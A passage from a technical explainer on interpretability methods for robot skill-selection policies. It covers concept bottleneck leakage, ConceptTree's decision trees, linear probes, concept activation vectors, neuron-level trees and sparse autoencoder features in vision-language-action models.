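Each figure is the best of seven depths, from 4 to 10. Picking the best result inflates every figure, especially where repeated training runs differ widely, as they do for Coffee and Heat-Bread. With the depth fixed at 7, the main result for Coffee is only 37.1 per cent. The choice of depth can't explain the fall in Cola, though, because it occurred at every depth.

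The skill loss is meant to keep the information in the concept values that matters for choosing a skill. Wen and colleagues argue that this helps most where the stages of a task look alike, as in Coffee, and acknowledge that it can "over-distort the concept space" in easier tasks. One can also argue that it might pull some values closer to the truth, because the expert's skill labels are correct, while the concept labels came from a vision-language model that may have misjudged a little liquid in a pot. The frozen image network also limits the distortion, because training can reweight its features but not create new ones.

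The completion rate doesn't show whether the concept values leak other information, because it measures the skill. A door value that also encodes the step would raise it just as a more accurate door value would. Leakage would also be hard to spot in the tree, because every input has a sensible name and a path through leaky values would look as reasonable as any other. So it isn't ruled out by Wen and colleagues' observation that the concepts tested most often are the ones a person would expect.

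The Coffee result may involve leakage. The preheating pour and the main pour, steps 8 and 9, may look the same to the tree even when it also has the previous step's concepts. If so, a tree that used only the truth of the concepts could complete at most 8 of the 11 steps, or 73 per cent. Choosing at random between the two pours in the best proportion would raise the average to 76 per cent, still below the reported 80.4 per cent. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) defines leakage as accuracy above the best that the true concepts allow. If a little coffee is visible in the pot after preheating, these limits don't apply and the improvement may be genuine. Checking the images would settle the question.

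In Cola, the previous step already makes all nine descriptions different, so the tree does not need leaked information. But the skill classifier does not see the previous step, so it cannot distinguish adding the straw from throwing away the can. A large λ then rewards concept values that differ between these two steps for reasons unrelated to the concepts' names, which may be why results on Cola deteriorate. Heat-Bread has the same structure and also does worst at λ = 1, though its results vary too much between runs to be strong evidence.

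### Checking the values against human labels

Wen and colleagues do not report the accuracy of their concept values against human labels, although such figures can be obtained for robots. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) reports the accuracy of each concept in a bottleneck model trained on LIBERO-90, a set of robot manipulation tasks. The average accuracy on held-out data was 91.9 per cent.

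For ConceptTree, the images to label are those from the moments of choice in the evaluation runs. Heat-Bread has 70 of these images, which require 770 yes-or-no answers, and the four tasks together require 4,715. Two people should label the images without seeing the network's values or the chosen skill, then discuss any disagreements. Precision (the share of "yes" readings that are right) and recall (the share of true cases found) should be reported for each concept. Accuracy would be misleading because bread is on the plate at only one step in seven, so a network that always answered "no" would be 86 per cent accurate. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2025) reports precision and recall for a vision-language model's labels on bird photographs. Precision was 0.92 but recall was only 0.66, so the model's "yes" answers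 were mostly right but it missed a third of the true cases.

The same human labels can expose leakage. One test is to take only the images in which people agree that the door is open and see whether the door value still predicts the step. Parisini and colleagues turn this idea into a score based on mutual information, I, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. For concept i it is

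CTL_i = max(0, [I(ĉ_i; y) − I(c_i; y)] / H(y))

Here ĉ_i is the network's value, c_i the true label, y the correct skill and H(y) the uncertainty about the skill beforehand. In the example of steps 3 and 6, the true door label gives no information about which of the two skills is correct, while the values 0.95 and 0.75 determine it completely, so the score is 1. Across eight datasets, a higher average score correlated with a larger loss of accuracy when true labels replaced the values (coefficients from 0.49 to 0.84). A low score is reassuring only if the decision comes from the concepts. In *Measuring What Matters* (2026), one model scored almost zero because it predicted the label directly from the image. ConceptTree's tree can't bypass the concepts, but 70 images from ten similar runs are a small sample for estimating mutual information.

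Replacing the values with the human labels and rerunning the same tree needs no such estimate. If the completion rate drops, the tree was relying on something other than whether the concepts were true. If it doesn't, leakage may still be present. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) pairs this test with another that needs no human labels: shuffling the concept labels among the training images, so that they no longer describe the scenes, and retraining. A tree that still chose skills well would show that the concept layer can pass on the choice of skill even when its outputs don't match the concepts they are named after. Training takes two minutes per task, so Wen and colleagues could run this test for every λ in an afternoon.

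### Keeping a value to its name

Rounding each value to 0 or 1 before the tree sees it removes the small differences that leakage depends on. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) applied rounding to data in which the concepts had no bearing on the answer, and accuracy fell to about 50 per cent, as it should. For the bread robot, rounding would also have turned the 0.555, which the tree's own threshold rejected, into a correct "yes". But rounding doesn't prevent all leakage. Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless 0-or-1 concepts could together reveal a good deal about the image. Training with a skill loss could also still flip a concept to the wrong answer at a particular step, though human labels would catch that error.

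Other remedies change the training. In *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025) point out that the usual loss requires an output to contain its concept but doesn't prevent it from containing more. They add a penalty that pulls the output towards one fixed number when the concept is true and another when it is false. In the bread robot, this penalty would directly discourage a door value that differs between steps 3 and 6. *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports that a method with a leakage penalty cut leakage about the task by 30 per cent, from 0.208 to 0.145, and made the concepts more accurate. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports consistent improvements on three image datasets, but it uses two older scores that Parisini and colleagues found unreliable. One of those scores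 was well above zero even for models that could not leak.

Ragkousis and Parbhoo confine leakage instead of removing it. They first grow a tree on true 0-or-1 concepts. Where a branch ends with cases it can't separate, they extend it with tests on the exact values, and they count the uncertainty each added test removes as leakage. In one branch of a digit task, an added test on length removed 0.23 bits and raised accuracy from 45 to 58 per cent. A reader of such a path can see where the 0-or-1 concepts were no longer enough to separate the cases. Confining leakage can lower accuracy considerably, though. On bird photographs with an incomplete concept list, this tree reached 47.4 per cent, against 55.6 per cent for one that could use exact values throughout.

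Espinosa Zarlenga (2026) argues in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* that real concept lists are nearly always incomplete, and that an incomplete list makes some leakage necessary. His example is a bird classifier with 22 concepts and 500 extra unnamed outputs. It reached 73.3 per cent accuracy, against 47.6 per cent for a model without leakage, and it predicted the concepts about as accurately. He trained it with an added loss on the decisions it made when all its concepts were set to their true values, and correcting concepts then improved its decisions. Its five most heavily weighted inputs for each species were also nearly the same as those of the model without leakage.

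His argument doesn't cover ConceptTree as it stands. He calls leakage benign only if the extra information is in a part of the model that an edit doesn't change. ConceptTree has a single number for each concept, so correcting the door value also erases whatever that value encoded about the step. A tree could follow his design by taking one or two unnamed inputs in addition to the concepts. The engineer would then find a test on an unnamed number in the path, which would explain little, but the engineer wouldn't mistake it for a test of the door.

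## Finding concepts inside a policy that is already trained

Builders who want to keep a network that already works well can look for concepts in its activations instead of adding a concept layer. Suppose the bread robot ran such a network and selected "open the microwave" when the door was already open and the bread was inside. An engineer would want to know whether the activations contained the information that the door was open and whether that information affected the choice, which is much harder to establish.

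### Linear probes

A linear probe takes the activations h of one layer and computes a value for each concept:

ŷ = σ(Wh + b)

W holds one row of weights per concept, b holds one constant per concept, and σ is the sigmoid that ConceptTree's concept layer also uses. The arithmetic is almost the same as in that layer, but here the policy does not use the result. Training adjusts only W and b. The engineer needs access to the activations and a correct label for every concept in every recorded frame.

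*Probing a Vision-Language-Action Model for Symbolic States* reports 66 probes on OpenVLA, two for each of the 33 hidden layers of its language model. In each layer, one probe predicted which of 224 statements about objects were true, such as "bowl 1 is on the plate", and the other did the same for 12 statements about the action, such as "the gripper holds bowl 1" or "the arm should move towards the plate". The data came from five successful runs of each of ten simulated tasks, with labels computed from the simulator. Each run went entirely into the training set or the test set, so similarity between neighbouring frames could not inflate the test accuracy. Accuracy was above 0.90 in most layers and much lower in the first. Object states did not appear in earlier layers than action states, contrary to the researchers' expectation.

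They warn that their data made the problem easy. Every task is to put a black bowl on a plate, and all the other objects start in the same places each time, so most relations hardly vary. The accuracy figures are also hard to interpret because a statement stayed in the data if it was true in 1 to 99 per cent of the training frames, so for the rarer ones a probe could score well by always predicting "false". The bowl is on the plate at the end of a run and never at the start, so a probe may be able to predict whether it is there just from the position of the arm, which indicates the stage of the run. And because all the runs succeeded, the data contain few of the frames an engineer would most want to examine, such as those after the robot has dropped the bowl and can't recover it.

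In *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026) trained probes on π0.5 while it controlled a real arm. This policy consists of a vision-language model and a second network, the action expert, which generates the movements. On attempts kept out of training, the probes on the action expert had median AUCs of 0.993 to 0.999, where 0.5 is guessing. A probe on an untrained copy of the expert did no better than chance, so recovering the concepts depends on the trained weights and not only on the input the network receives.

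If a probe works on new runs, a weighted sum of the layer's activations predicts the concept in scenes like the ones tested, but this does not show that the policy uses the concept. In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) identified the type of instruction from the activations with over 99 per cent accuracy, although it often did not affect the robots' behaviour. To get evidence that the policy uses a concept, one has to change the activations. Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues, in *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models*, combine probes with small corrections to the activations, and Grant and colleagues report that such corrections changed π0.5's grasp and its choice of object.

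### Concept activation vectors

The probe's weights for one concept define the direction in activation space along which the probe's value rises fastest. This direction, v, is a concept activation vector. To find the vector for "door open", an engineer records the activations for images with the door open and images with it closed, then fits a linear classifier that separates the two groups. The vector is perpendicular to the classifier's boundary and points towards the open-door side.

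The vector makes it possible to calculate whether a small push towards the concept would change the output. Cut the network at the chosen layer, so that the first part turns the image x into activations h and the second part, g, turns h into the score for one skill. For a small step ε along v,

g(h + εv) = g(h) + ε ∇g(h) · v + terms in ε² and higher

Here ∇g(h), the gradient, lists how fast the score changes with each activation. Subtracting g(h), dividing by ε and letting ε shrink to zero leaves the directional derivative:

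S(x) = ∇g(h) · v

Suppose a layer has only two activations, the gradient of the score for "close the microwave" is (0.5, −0.2), and the vector for "door open" is (0.6, 0.8). The derivative along that vector is S = 0.30 − 0.16 = 0.14. Because it is positive, moving the activations slightly towards "door open" would make closing the door more likely. The concept's score is the share of test images with a positive derivative.

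BaTCAVe, Sagar and colleagues' method, adapts this idea from image classification to robots. A robot's outputs are often continuous, so the user first defines an action concept, a condition that picks out the behaviour to explain, such as "the hand moves down and to the right while the gripper is open". For a policy that selects skills, the condition is that the policy chooses a particular skill.

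BaTCAVe also estimates how well the examples determine v. A layer may have thousands of activations and the engineer only a few dozen images, so many different boundaries separate the examples equally well, each with its own vector. Sagar and colleagues therefore estimate a probability distribution over v with Bayes' theorem:

p(v | examples, labels) ∝ p(labels | v, examples) × p(v)

The prior, p(v), is a normal distribution. The other factor is the probability that a linear classifier with direction v gives the examples their correct labels. The result has no simple formula, so they fit an approximation to it and draw R vectors from that. With n test images, the mean score is

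s̄ = (1 / Rn) × the number of pairs (x, v) for which ∇g(h) · v > 0

The standard deviation of the score across the drawn vectors is its uncertainty.

Sagar and colleagues call an explanation "off-base" if the classifier can't separate held-out examples of the concept from the rest, and say users shouldn't trust it. If the classifier separates them but the uncertainty is high, the explanation is imprecise. The two sets of examples may be too similar or, more probably, the test images may be too uniform, but the method doesn't show which. Sagar and colleagues trust an explanation when the classifier is accurate and the uncertainty is low. They leave the thresholds to the user, who should set stricter ones to approve a self-driving car than to debug an arm on an assembly line.

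However, a vector with low uncertainty may still represent something other than the concept it is named after. If the robot's arm reaches towards the handle in most of the open-door images, v partly represents the arm. More images of the same kind would reduce the uncertainty without correcting the vector.

### BaTCAVe on an arm and a small wheeled robot

Sagar and colleagues tested BaTCAVe on a simulated arm whose policy received sensor readings instead of images. Each concept was a group of readings, such as the object's position. To represent a concept, they kept the real values for its group and filled the other inputs with random numbers. The table gives some of the scores for movements along the X axis and upwards.

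| Task and movement | Object | Hand position | Hand orientation | Gripper opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lift cube, X | 0.84 ± 0.31 | 0.42 ± 0.40 | 0.42 ± 0.49 | 0.42 ± 0.49 |
| Lift cube, up | 0.98 ± 0.10 | 0.99 ± 0.04 | 0.42 ± 0.49 | 0.39 ± 0.48 |
| Pick and place, X | 1.00 ± 0.00 | 0.54 ± 0.49 | 0.96 ± 0.16 | 0.09 ± 0.09 |
| Nut assembly, X | 0.64 ± 0.47 | 0.59 ± 0.49 | 0.44 ± 0.49 | 0.87 ± 0.32 |

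When the arm lifts the cube, the positions of the object and the hand have high scores with little uncertainty, which makes sense. The entries of 0.42 ± 0.49 give almost no information. A score between 0 and 1 with mean s can't have a standard deviation above √(s(1 − s)), which is 0.49 for a mean of 0.42. These entries reach that maximum, so about 42 per cent of the drawn vectors push the output up on practically every input and the rest on practically none. Many entries in the full results are like this. One entry, 0.28 ± 0.73, must be a mistake, because the standard deviation of a score between 0 and 1 can't exceed 0.5.

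Sagar and colleagues treat a higher score as a better explanation, but low scores are easy to misread because the score only measures how often the derivative is positive. In nut assembly, the object readings score 0.005 ± 0.07 for upward movement. That could mean they have no effect, or that they push the arm down almost every time, which would be as informative as a score near 1. In a driving simulation, the score was 0 at the last image-processing layer and 0.822 at a later one. Sagar and colleagues used this as part of their case that the image encoder was not the source of the errors, but the sign of the derivative alone can't support that conclusion. The score also ignores size, so a derivative of 0.001 counts as much as one of 10. Anyone who uses the method should report the average derivative next to the score.

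The JetBot, the small wheeled robot whose network treated an orange box as a dark object, is the better demonstration. The network had learned from 175 images with the box and 175 without. Sagar and colleagues showed the training images and a description of the network to 20 engineering students who had at least a year's experience of training neural networks, without telling them the aim. Many expected the network to have learned orange. The explanation also pointed to a repair. When the researchers retrained only the last layer instead of the whole network, orange became more prominent than darkness, as they had intended.

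However, BaTCAVe could find darkness only because the researchers had listed it as a concept to test, along with orangeness and distance. The score for darkness also came from comparing dark images with light ones, while the score for orangeness came from comparing orange images with coloured noise, a much cruder difference. The brightness test described earlier is therefore stronger evidence that darkness mattered. The scores for image concepts were very uncertain when the arm's policy used a camera, as the bread robot's policy would.

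For "door open" and "close the microwave", a precise score near 1 would mean that moving the activations slightly along the door vector raises the score for closing on nearly all the test images. It wouldn't show what happens when the door actually opens, because that shifts the activations by a large amount and in many directions at once.

### Trees fitted to single neurons

Probes and concept vectors are used to look for a chosen concept in a layer. Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Interpretability of Neural Policies of Robots with Disentangled Representation*, instead start with a neuron and look for a description of the situations in which it responds. They work with small control networks and need recordings of the neuron's response at each moment and of the robot's true state, such as its joint angles and speeds.

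For each neuron, the method fits a decision tree that predicts the neuron's response from the state. Each path through the tree describes one kind of situation, such as "back thigh forward and front shin moving fast", and gives the response to expect there. Unlike trees that imitate a whole policy, these trees do not predict what the robot does next.

The true state may not be available once the robot is in use, especially if it has only a camera. Wang and colleagues therefore train a second classifier in the opposite direction, from the neuron's response to the decision path. At run time, this classifier takes the response and returns a path, and the tests along the path describe the robot's situation.

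Wang and colleagues tried this on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner that moves in a plane. The activity of neuron 7 rose and fell with the phases of the gait. Its tree used the position of the back thigh and the speed of the front shin to distinguish roughly between the stance and flight phases. Neuron 3 responded most strongly when the runner was about to lose its balance, either by tripping because a foot touched down too early or by flipping forwards. They suggest monitoring such neurons to detect failures.

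The second classifier is much less convincing than these examples. In HalfCheetah, only 48 to 59 per cent of the tests in the paths it returned were true of the robot's actual state, depending on the type of network. Random guessing would give about 50 per cent. A neuron's response is a single number, and many different states produce the same one, so engineers can't reliably infer the state from it alone. The trees are still useful for describing a neuron when the state is known.

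Wang and colleagues also measure whether a behaviour has a neuron of its own, using the mutual information gap. For each decision path P, let z₁ be the response of the neuron that gives the most information about whether the robot is on that path. The gap compares this neuron with the best of the others, whose responses are z_j:

gap(P) = [ I(z₁; P) − max over j of ( I(z_j; P) − I(z_j; P; P_j) ) ] / H(P)

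I(z; P) is the mutual information between a neuron's response and the path, and H(P) is the uncertainty about the path before the response is known. The last term corrects for overlap between P and P_j, the path that neuron j matches best. For example, if P is "running fast" and P_j is "running slowly", a neuron that matches one gives some information about the other without mixing the two up. Suppose the uncertainty is 1 bit, the best neuron gives 0.7 bits, and the runner-up gives 0.3 bits, of which 0.1 is due to overlap. The gap is then 0.7 − (0.3 − 0.1) = 0.5. The measure for the whole network is the average over all paths.

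On HalfCheetah, the average gap was 0.22 for neural circuit policies, a type of sparsely wired network, and 0.15 to 0.19 for the other five types. So even in the best networks, several neurons usually shared the information about a behaviour. A high gap wouldn't guarantee that a neuron has one meaning, because a single neuron could hold the information about several paths. Higher gaps tended to go with smaller trees, with rank correlations of 0.42 to 0.50. Wang and colleagues use tree size as a proxy for readability because an earlier study linked it to people's response times, but they did not test their own trees on people.

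The same procedure could use concepts in place of joint angles, so that a tree for one neuron of the bread robot might test "door open" and then "bread inside microwave". For a VLA, it would have to handle many thousands of neurons. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models* names directions inside large policies without labelled frames, by comparing them with the vectors for words in each policy's own language model. Some of these directions correspond to speed or direction of motion, and activating them changed how the robot moved, both in simulation and on a real arm. But no single word matches a relation like "bread inside microwave".

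### Sparse autoencoders

A large network has to represent far more things than one layer has activations. It spreads each thing over many activations, and each activation helps represent many things. This is called superposition, and it limits what can be learned from single neurons. Ahmed and colleagues looked for feed-forward neurons in OpenVLA that reliably matched one of their concepts and found none.

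A sparse autoencoder is an extra network that tries to undo the mixing. It learns a large stock of directions, or features, and rebuilds each set of activations as a sum of a few of them. In MIND, the method of Ahmed and colleagues, the rebuilt version of the activations x is

x̂ = b + Σ αᵢuᵢ

Each uᵢ is a direction of length 1, αᵢ is how strongly feature i is on, and b is a constant. The encoder computes the strengths from x and sets negative results to zero, so that a feature can be completely off. Training minimises

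‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ αᵢ

The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt activations, and the second penalises having features on. The autoencoder needs many recorded activations but no concept labels. For one layer of OpenVLA with 4,096 activations, Ahmed and colleagues trained 16,384 features and chose λ so that about 50 were on at a time. Other systems directly fix how many features are on. *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail* (2026) keeps the 64 strongest of 2,048 features and uses them to search 500 recorded runs for signs of success and failure.

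The features rebuild the activations only approximately. In OpenVLA, the 50 or so features left 22 per cent of the variation unexplained on new starting positions, so any explanation built on them omits whatever that part contains.

An autoencoder can reproduce its training data closely and still leave out information the policy needs. A VLA computes separate activations for every image patch, every word and every part of the coming action. Grant and colleagues averaged the activations of π0.5 over its 50 action positions, trained an autoencoder on the averages, and put the rebuilt values back into the policy. The autoencoder explained more than 95 per cent of the variation, but the success rate fell from 89.9 to 3.3 per cent, because averaging had erased the differences between approaching an object, handling it and finishing. SmolVLA, a smaller policy, did equally well with and without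 averaging. It is therefore safest to process each position separately unless a test like this shows that averaging is harmless.

### Giving the features names

The autoencoder only numbers its features, so someone has to work out what each one represents. In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models*, Swann, McGranahan and colleagues (2026) did this by eye, plotting when a feature was on during an episode, looking at the camera images from those moments, and comparing the episodes in which it was strongest. They judged 95 of 120 randomly sampled features from π0.5 and OpenVLA to be interpretable. One feature came on whenever the robot grasped or placed an object, twice in tasks with one object and four times in tasks with two. The 95 also include features that respond to one particular scene, so not all of them match reusable concepts.

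People can nearly always find something in common among the moments when a feature is most active, so Ahmed and colleagues use a fixed rule to name features. They write the list of concepts first and have the simulator label every frame. A feature may take a concept's name if the concept is true at least 90 per cent of the time when the feature is on (precision), the feature is on for at least 5 per cent of the time when the concept is true (recall), and the feature has come on at least 50 times. If several concepts qualify, the one with the highest recall is used. The name must then meet the same limits on held-out episodes, and no single episode may supply more than half of the cases.

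On four simulated tasks with π0.5, the rule matched between 42 and 53 concepts per task to a feature. It matched only 13 to 16 concepts when applied to the raw activations, and 8 to 11 when applied to random directions. On a task where a real arm placed a pot on a stove and a lid on the pot, features at the last word of the instruction matched 11 concepts about the state of the scene or the robot and three about the next action. Raw activations at the same position matched none, although linear probes found every concept there. So where labels exist, a probe will find more concepts than an autoencoder.

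The low limit on recall matters for decision trees built on these features. When a feature named "bread inside microwave" is on, the bread is probably inside, but one can conclude very little when it is off, because it may be off in up to 95 per cent of the frames with bread inside. The "no" branch of a test on this feature would therefore mix frames with and without bread inside.

Other rules match features to whole tasks or to events. Grant and colleagues, who trained more than 520 autoencoders on five VLAs, compare a feature's activity in tasks that involve a concept with its activity in tasks that don't. They multiply the standardised difference by how often the feature is among the strongest. They found features for 79 concepts. Because this method compares tasks, it could give the name "pouring" to a feature for the background of the pouring tasks. *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders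 for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) avoids some of this risk by scoring features against events within the recorded runs. It identifies those events without using the autoencoder.

### How many features are general

Swann and colleagues concluded that most features are memorised, meaning that they respond to a particular episode or scene. They labelled 30 features by hand and trained a classifier on four statistics. For the LIBERO tasks, the probability that a feature is general is

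σ(−4.20 + 1.89o + 1.80c + 0.52a − 0.36r)

Here o is the number of times the feature turns on per episode, c is the share of episodes in which it turns on, a is its average peak strength, and r is how long it stays on each time, as a share of the episode. By this measure, 97 per cent of the features in π0.5's vision-language model were memorised after training on LIBERO, and 89 per cent after training on DROID, a larger and more varied dataset. For OpenVLA, the figure was above 99 per cent.

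The classifier favours features for brief, repeated events and may misjudge concepts that describe a lasting state. Suppose a "door open" feature comes on once in every episode, stays on for half of it and has a peak strength of 1. The sum in the brackets is −0.17, which gives a probability of 0.46, so the classifier labels the feature as memorised even though it appears in every episode. The classifier was right about all 30 hand-labelled features when tested on each in turn, but Swann and colleagues had left out the ambiguous ones. As they note, the comparison between datasets is more reliable than the percentages.

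Ahmed and colleagues blame the result on Swann and colleagues' method. They argue that the autoencoder worked on activations averaged over all positions, and that nobody tested the features' names on new episodes. But Ahmed and colleagues' own results are also compatible with only a small share of the features being general. In the stove task, at most 150 of the 8,192 features in the vision-language model (less than 2 per cent) kept a name on new attempts. The rest may be memorised, or they may respond to something not on the concept list. For an explanation, the share hardly matters as long as each relevant concept has at least one dependable feature.

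*Beyond Task Success* (2026) further divides general features into reactive ones, which reflect the current scene or phase, and predictive ones, which activate before a later phase or action. An explanation of a skill choice must distinguish the two. A feature that activates because the robot is about to close the door is evidence of the decision, while a feature for the open door could be a reason for it.

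### Turning a feature up

A feature's name describes when the feature is on. To find out whether the feature also affects the robot, researchers hold it at a high value while the policy runs. Swann and colleagues did this with a feature that normally came on when the gripper was above an object, just before a grasp. In all three tasks they tried, the robot moved to the object and hovered over it without picking it up. When they held a feature for carrying an object high, the robot skipped the grasp and went straight to the goal, and in one run it pushed the basket out of the way.

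Ahmed and colleagues measured the effect on OpenVLA for fourteen motion concepts, such as moving along an axis in one direction. For twelve of them, turning up the named feature raised the share of steps in that direction from at most 25 per cent to at least 92 per cent. Turning up other features or random directions at the same strength raised the share by no more than 8 percentage points.

On π0.5, turning up a feature reduced the movement it normally accompanied. One feature was active when the robot was about to move in the positive X direction, but when the researchers turned it up, such moves fell from 36 to 6 per cent of steps. All nine features they tested at one layer pointed against the direction that would cause the movement, and so did the directions found by labelled probes. A concept activation vector is also a direction found by a labelled probe, so BaTCAVe would probably give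 these concepts scores near 0 on π0.5. A user who read those scores as a sign that the concepts were irrelevant would discard directions that strongly affect the movement.

Switching features off gives less clear results. Grant and colleagues found that it had no effect on success in 28 to 92 per cent of concept-task combinations, probably because several features carry the same information. But at most layers of π0.5's action expert, switching off a single feature cut the success rate by at least 50 percentage points in 40 per cent or more of the combinations. When the robot fails completely, we can't tell whether the feature was named correctly.

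Ahmed and colleagues found only features for motion decisions. Matching is the only evidence for their state names, such as "bowl grasped", and a skill choice in the bread task depends on states like these.

MIND nevertheless uses both kinds of feature to explain failures. It applies a linear formula to the recent activity of the named features to compute a failure score, and raises an alarm when the score stays high for three frames. Because the formula is a sum, each concept's share of the score can be calculated exactly. If the feature for closing the gripper is on while the one for "gripper near bowl" is off, MIND reports that the policy decided to close the gripper too early. In simulation with π0.5, the alarm caught 99 per cent of failures, with false alarms in 3 per cent of successful runs. A monitor that used all the activations caught 95 per cent, with 6 per cent false alarms.

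The explanations were much weaker than the alarms. A language model wrote a short note from the record of named features, and it identified the right type of failure in 15 of 48 cases on OpenVLA and in 3 of 8 on the real stove task. On the stove task, it mainly confused failing to grasp the lid with failing to place it, because features for holding the lid came on briefly in attempts where the robot never held it.

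## Fitting a decision tree over concepts

ConceptTree learns a rule that combines concept values to select a skill. Each training frame comes with its concept values and the skill the expert used, and a standard program builds a decision tree that predicts the skill from those values.

### How a tree grows

The program starts with all the training frames in one group. It finds the test that best separates them by skill, divides the group with that test, and repeats this in each part. When all the frames in a part have the same skill, the path ends in a leaf that selects that skill.

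Each test compares one concept value with a threshold. *Improved Use of Continuous Attributes in C4.5* (Quinlan, 1996) gives the usual way to find candidate thresholds, which is to sort the frames by the concept's value and take the midpoint between each pair of neighbouring values. A concept with N different values therefore has N − 1 candidates.

The program ranks the candidates by entropy, which measures how mixed the skills in a group are. If p_k is the share of frames in group S that call for skill k, the entropy in bits is

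H(S) = −Σ p_k log₂ p_k

It is 0 if every frame calls for the same skill and 1 if two skills are equally common. The information gain of a test is the entropy before the split minus the average entropy of the two parts, weighted by their size:

Gain = H(S) − (n_L / n) H(S_L) − (n_R / n) H(S_R)

Suppose there are eight frames with the microwave open, four for each of two skills, and the concept layer has given these values:

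| Frame | Correct skill | Bread inside microwave | Bread on surface |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | move the bread in | 0.08 | 0.86 |
| 2 | move the bread in | 0.12 | 0.74 |
| 3 | move the bread in | 0.20 | 0.66 |
| 4 | move the bread in | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| 5 | close the microwave | 0.71 | 0.81 |
| 6 | close the microwave | 0.80 | 0.52 |
| 7 | close the microwave | 0.88 | 0.41 |
| 8 | close the microwave | 0.93 | 0.18 |

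The entropy before any test is 1 bit. For "bread inside microwave", the best threshold is 0.51, midway between 0.31 and 0.71. Each part of the split contains a single skill and has an entropy of 0, so the information gain is 1 bit.

"Bread on surface" does worse, perhaps because the floor of the microwave is arguably a surface too. Its best threshold, 0.59, puts three frames for moving and one for closing on one side, and one for moving and three for closing on the other. Each side has an entropy of −(¾ log₂ ¾ + ¼ log₂ ¼) = 0.81 bits, so the gain is only 0.19 bits. The program therefore chooses the test on "bread inside microwave", which completes the tree.

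Any threshold between 0.31 and 0.71 would have separated these frames equally well, and using the midpoint is only a convention. The same may be true of the 0.578 threshold in the mistaken choice described at the start. If no training frame had a value near 0.578, the data did not determine which side of the threshold a reading of 0.555 should fall on.

### Chance splits and other weaknesses

Concept values are decimals that differ in almost every frame, so the 1,750 frames for Heat-Bread can give over 19,000 candidate tests on 11 concepts. A few of these will separate some frames by luck. To correct for this, Quinlan subtracts log₂(N − 1) / n bits from each gain, where N is the number of distinct values the concept takes and n is the number of frames. With eight frames the penalty is 0.35 bits, which rules out the test on "bread on surface" and leaves the other with 0.65 bits. On 20 standard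 datasets, this penalty and a smaller change made trees 12 per cent smaller and reduced errors by 4 per cent on average. After Quinlan added twenty irrelevant attributes to each dataset, the changes made trees 34 per cent smaller and reduced errors by 10 per cent.

ConceptTree uses scikit-learn, an open-source Python library, which applies no such penalty by default. For 1,750 frames, the penalty would be a negligible 0.006 bits. But the 50 frames that follow the start of a skill are nearly alike, so the tree effectively learns from 35 moments of choice. Adding history inflates the number of examples further, because Wen and colleagues pair every frame of the previous skill with every frame of the current one within a run. This makes 2,500 examples per choice, or 87,500 for the task, all from the same 35 moments. The first choice has no previous step, so its own frames also serve as its history.

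The program also chooses each test without considering later ones. According to scikit-learn's guide *Decision Trees*, finding the best possible tree is NP-complete, so practical programs take the best test at each point and don't revisit it. This works badly when two concepts matter only in combination. If a robot had to inspect the microwave whenever the door had changed since the last step, the current and previous door readings would together determine whether it should inspect, but each alone could have an information gain of 0 bits.

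When several tests have the same gain, the program picks one at random, as scikit-learn's *sklearn.tree.DecisionTreeClassifier* explains. "Bread on plate" and "object on plate" are true in the same images, so chance or a tiny difference in their values can decide which one appears in the path. Scikit-learn's guide also warns that small changes in the training data can produce a completely different tree.

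Two settings control the result. The first is the class weights, which keep common skills from dominating. With K skills and n_k frames for skill k, each of those frames counts as

n / (K × n_k)

frames in the entropy. In Heat-Bread without history, opening and closing have 500 frames each and a weight of 0.7, while the three other skills have 250 frames each and a weight of 1.4.

The second is the maximum depth. Wen and colleagues set it to 7 tests per path, which allows up to 128 leaves. The scikit-learn guide suggests a depth of 3 for a first look at the data, and at least five samples in every leaf. But five nearly identical frames are no better evidence than one, so for data like these, the minimum per leaf would have to exceed 50 samples to keep a leaf from depending on a single moment.

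### The smallest tree for the bread task

If the concept layer read every concept perfectly, four tests would be enough for Heat-Bread with history. Two of them use the same previous door reading, on different branches:

| Door open now? | Door open one step earlier? | Skill |
|---|---|---|
| no | no | open the microwave |
| no | yes | set the switch |
| yes | yes | close the microwave |
| yes | no | if the bread is on the counter, move it in; otherwise, move it onto the plate |

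The growing procedure would find this tree or a very similar one. With all five skills weighted equally, the entropy at the top is log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits. Splitting on either the current or the previous door reading reduces the entropy by 0.97 bits, more than splitting on any other concept.

A path through this tree has 2.3 tests on average. The trees that Wen and colleagues trained had 12.6 tests in total and 3.8 per path, so most of their tests probably deal with imprecise concept values and are not part of the rule for heating bread.

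The small tree is correct at all seven steps, but it chooses to close the door without testing whether the bread is inside. In the expert's runs, the door's recent history indicates the stage of the task, and information gain favours concepts that do this.

### ConceptTree's experiment

Wen and colleagues tested their method on a Franka Emika Panda, a seven-joint arm, with a fixed camera at the side. All the methods used the same low-level policies, trained on human demonstrations and corrections. Of the four tasks, Fruits-Snacks requires nine choices, Heat-Bread seven, Cola nine and Coffee eleven.

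The researchers trained each method on five episodes per task, with five random seeds. For testing, they planned ten episodes of each of the first three tasks and five of Coffee, and varied the lighting, the positions of objects, and the kinds of irrelevant objects.

They compared the tree with four alternatives. The VLM policy is a vision-language model that receives the image and a task description and names the next skill directly. Label-free CBM is the CLIP-based method of Oikarinen and colleagues. The third is VLG-CBM, which Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024) developed for image classification. Its labels come from an object detector that draws boxes around whatever matches a phrase. A concept counts as present if the detector is confident enough about at least one box.

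The last alternative takes ConceptTree's own concept values and replaces the tree with a sparse linear classifier. It gives each skill a a score,

score(a) = b_a + Σ w_{a,k} c_k

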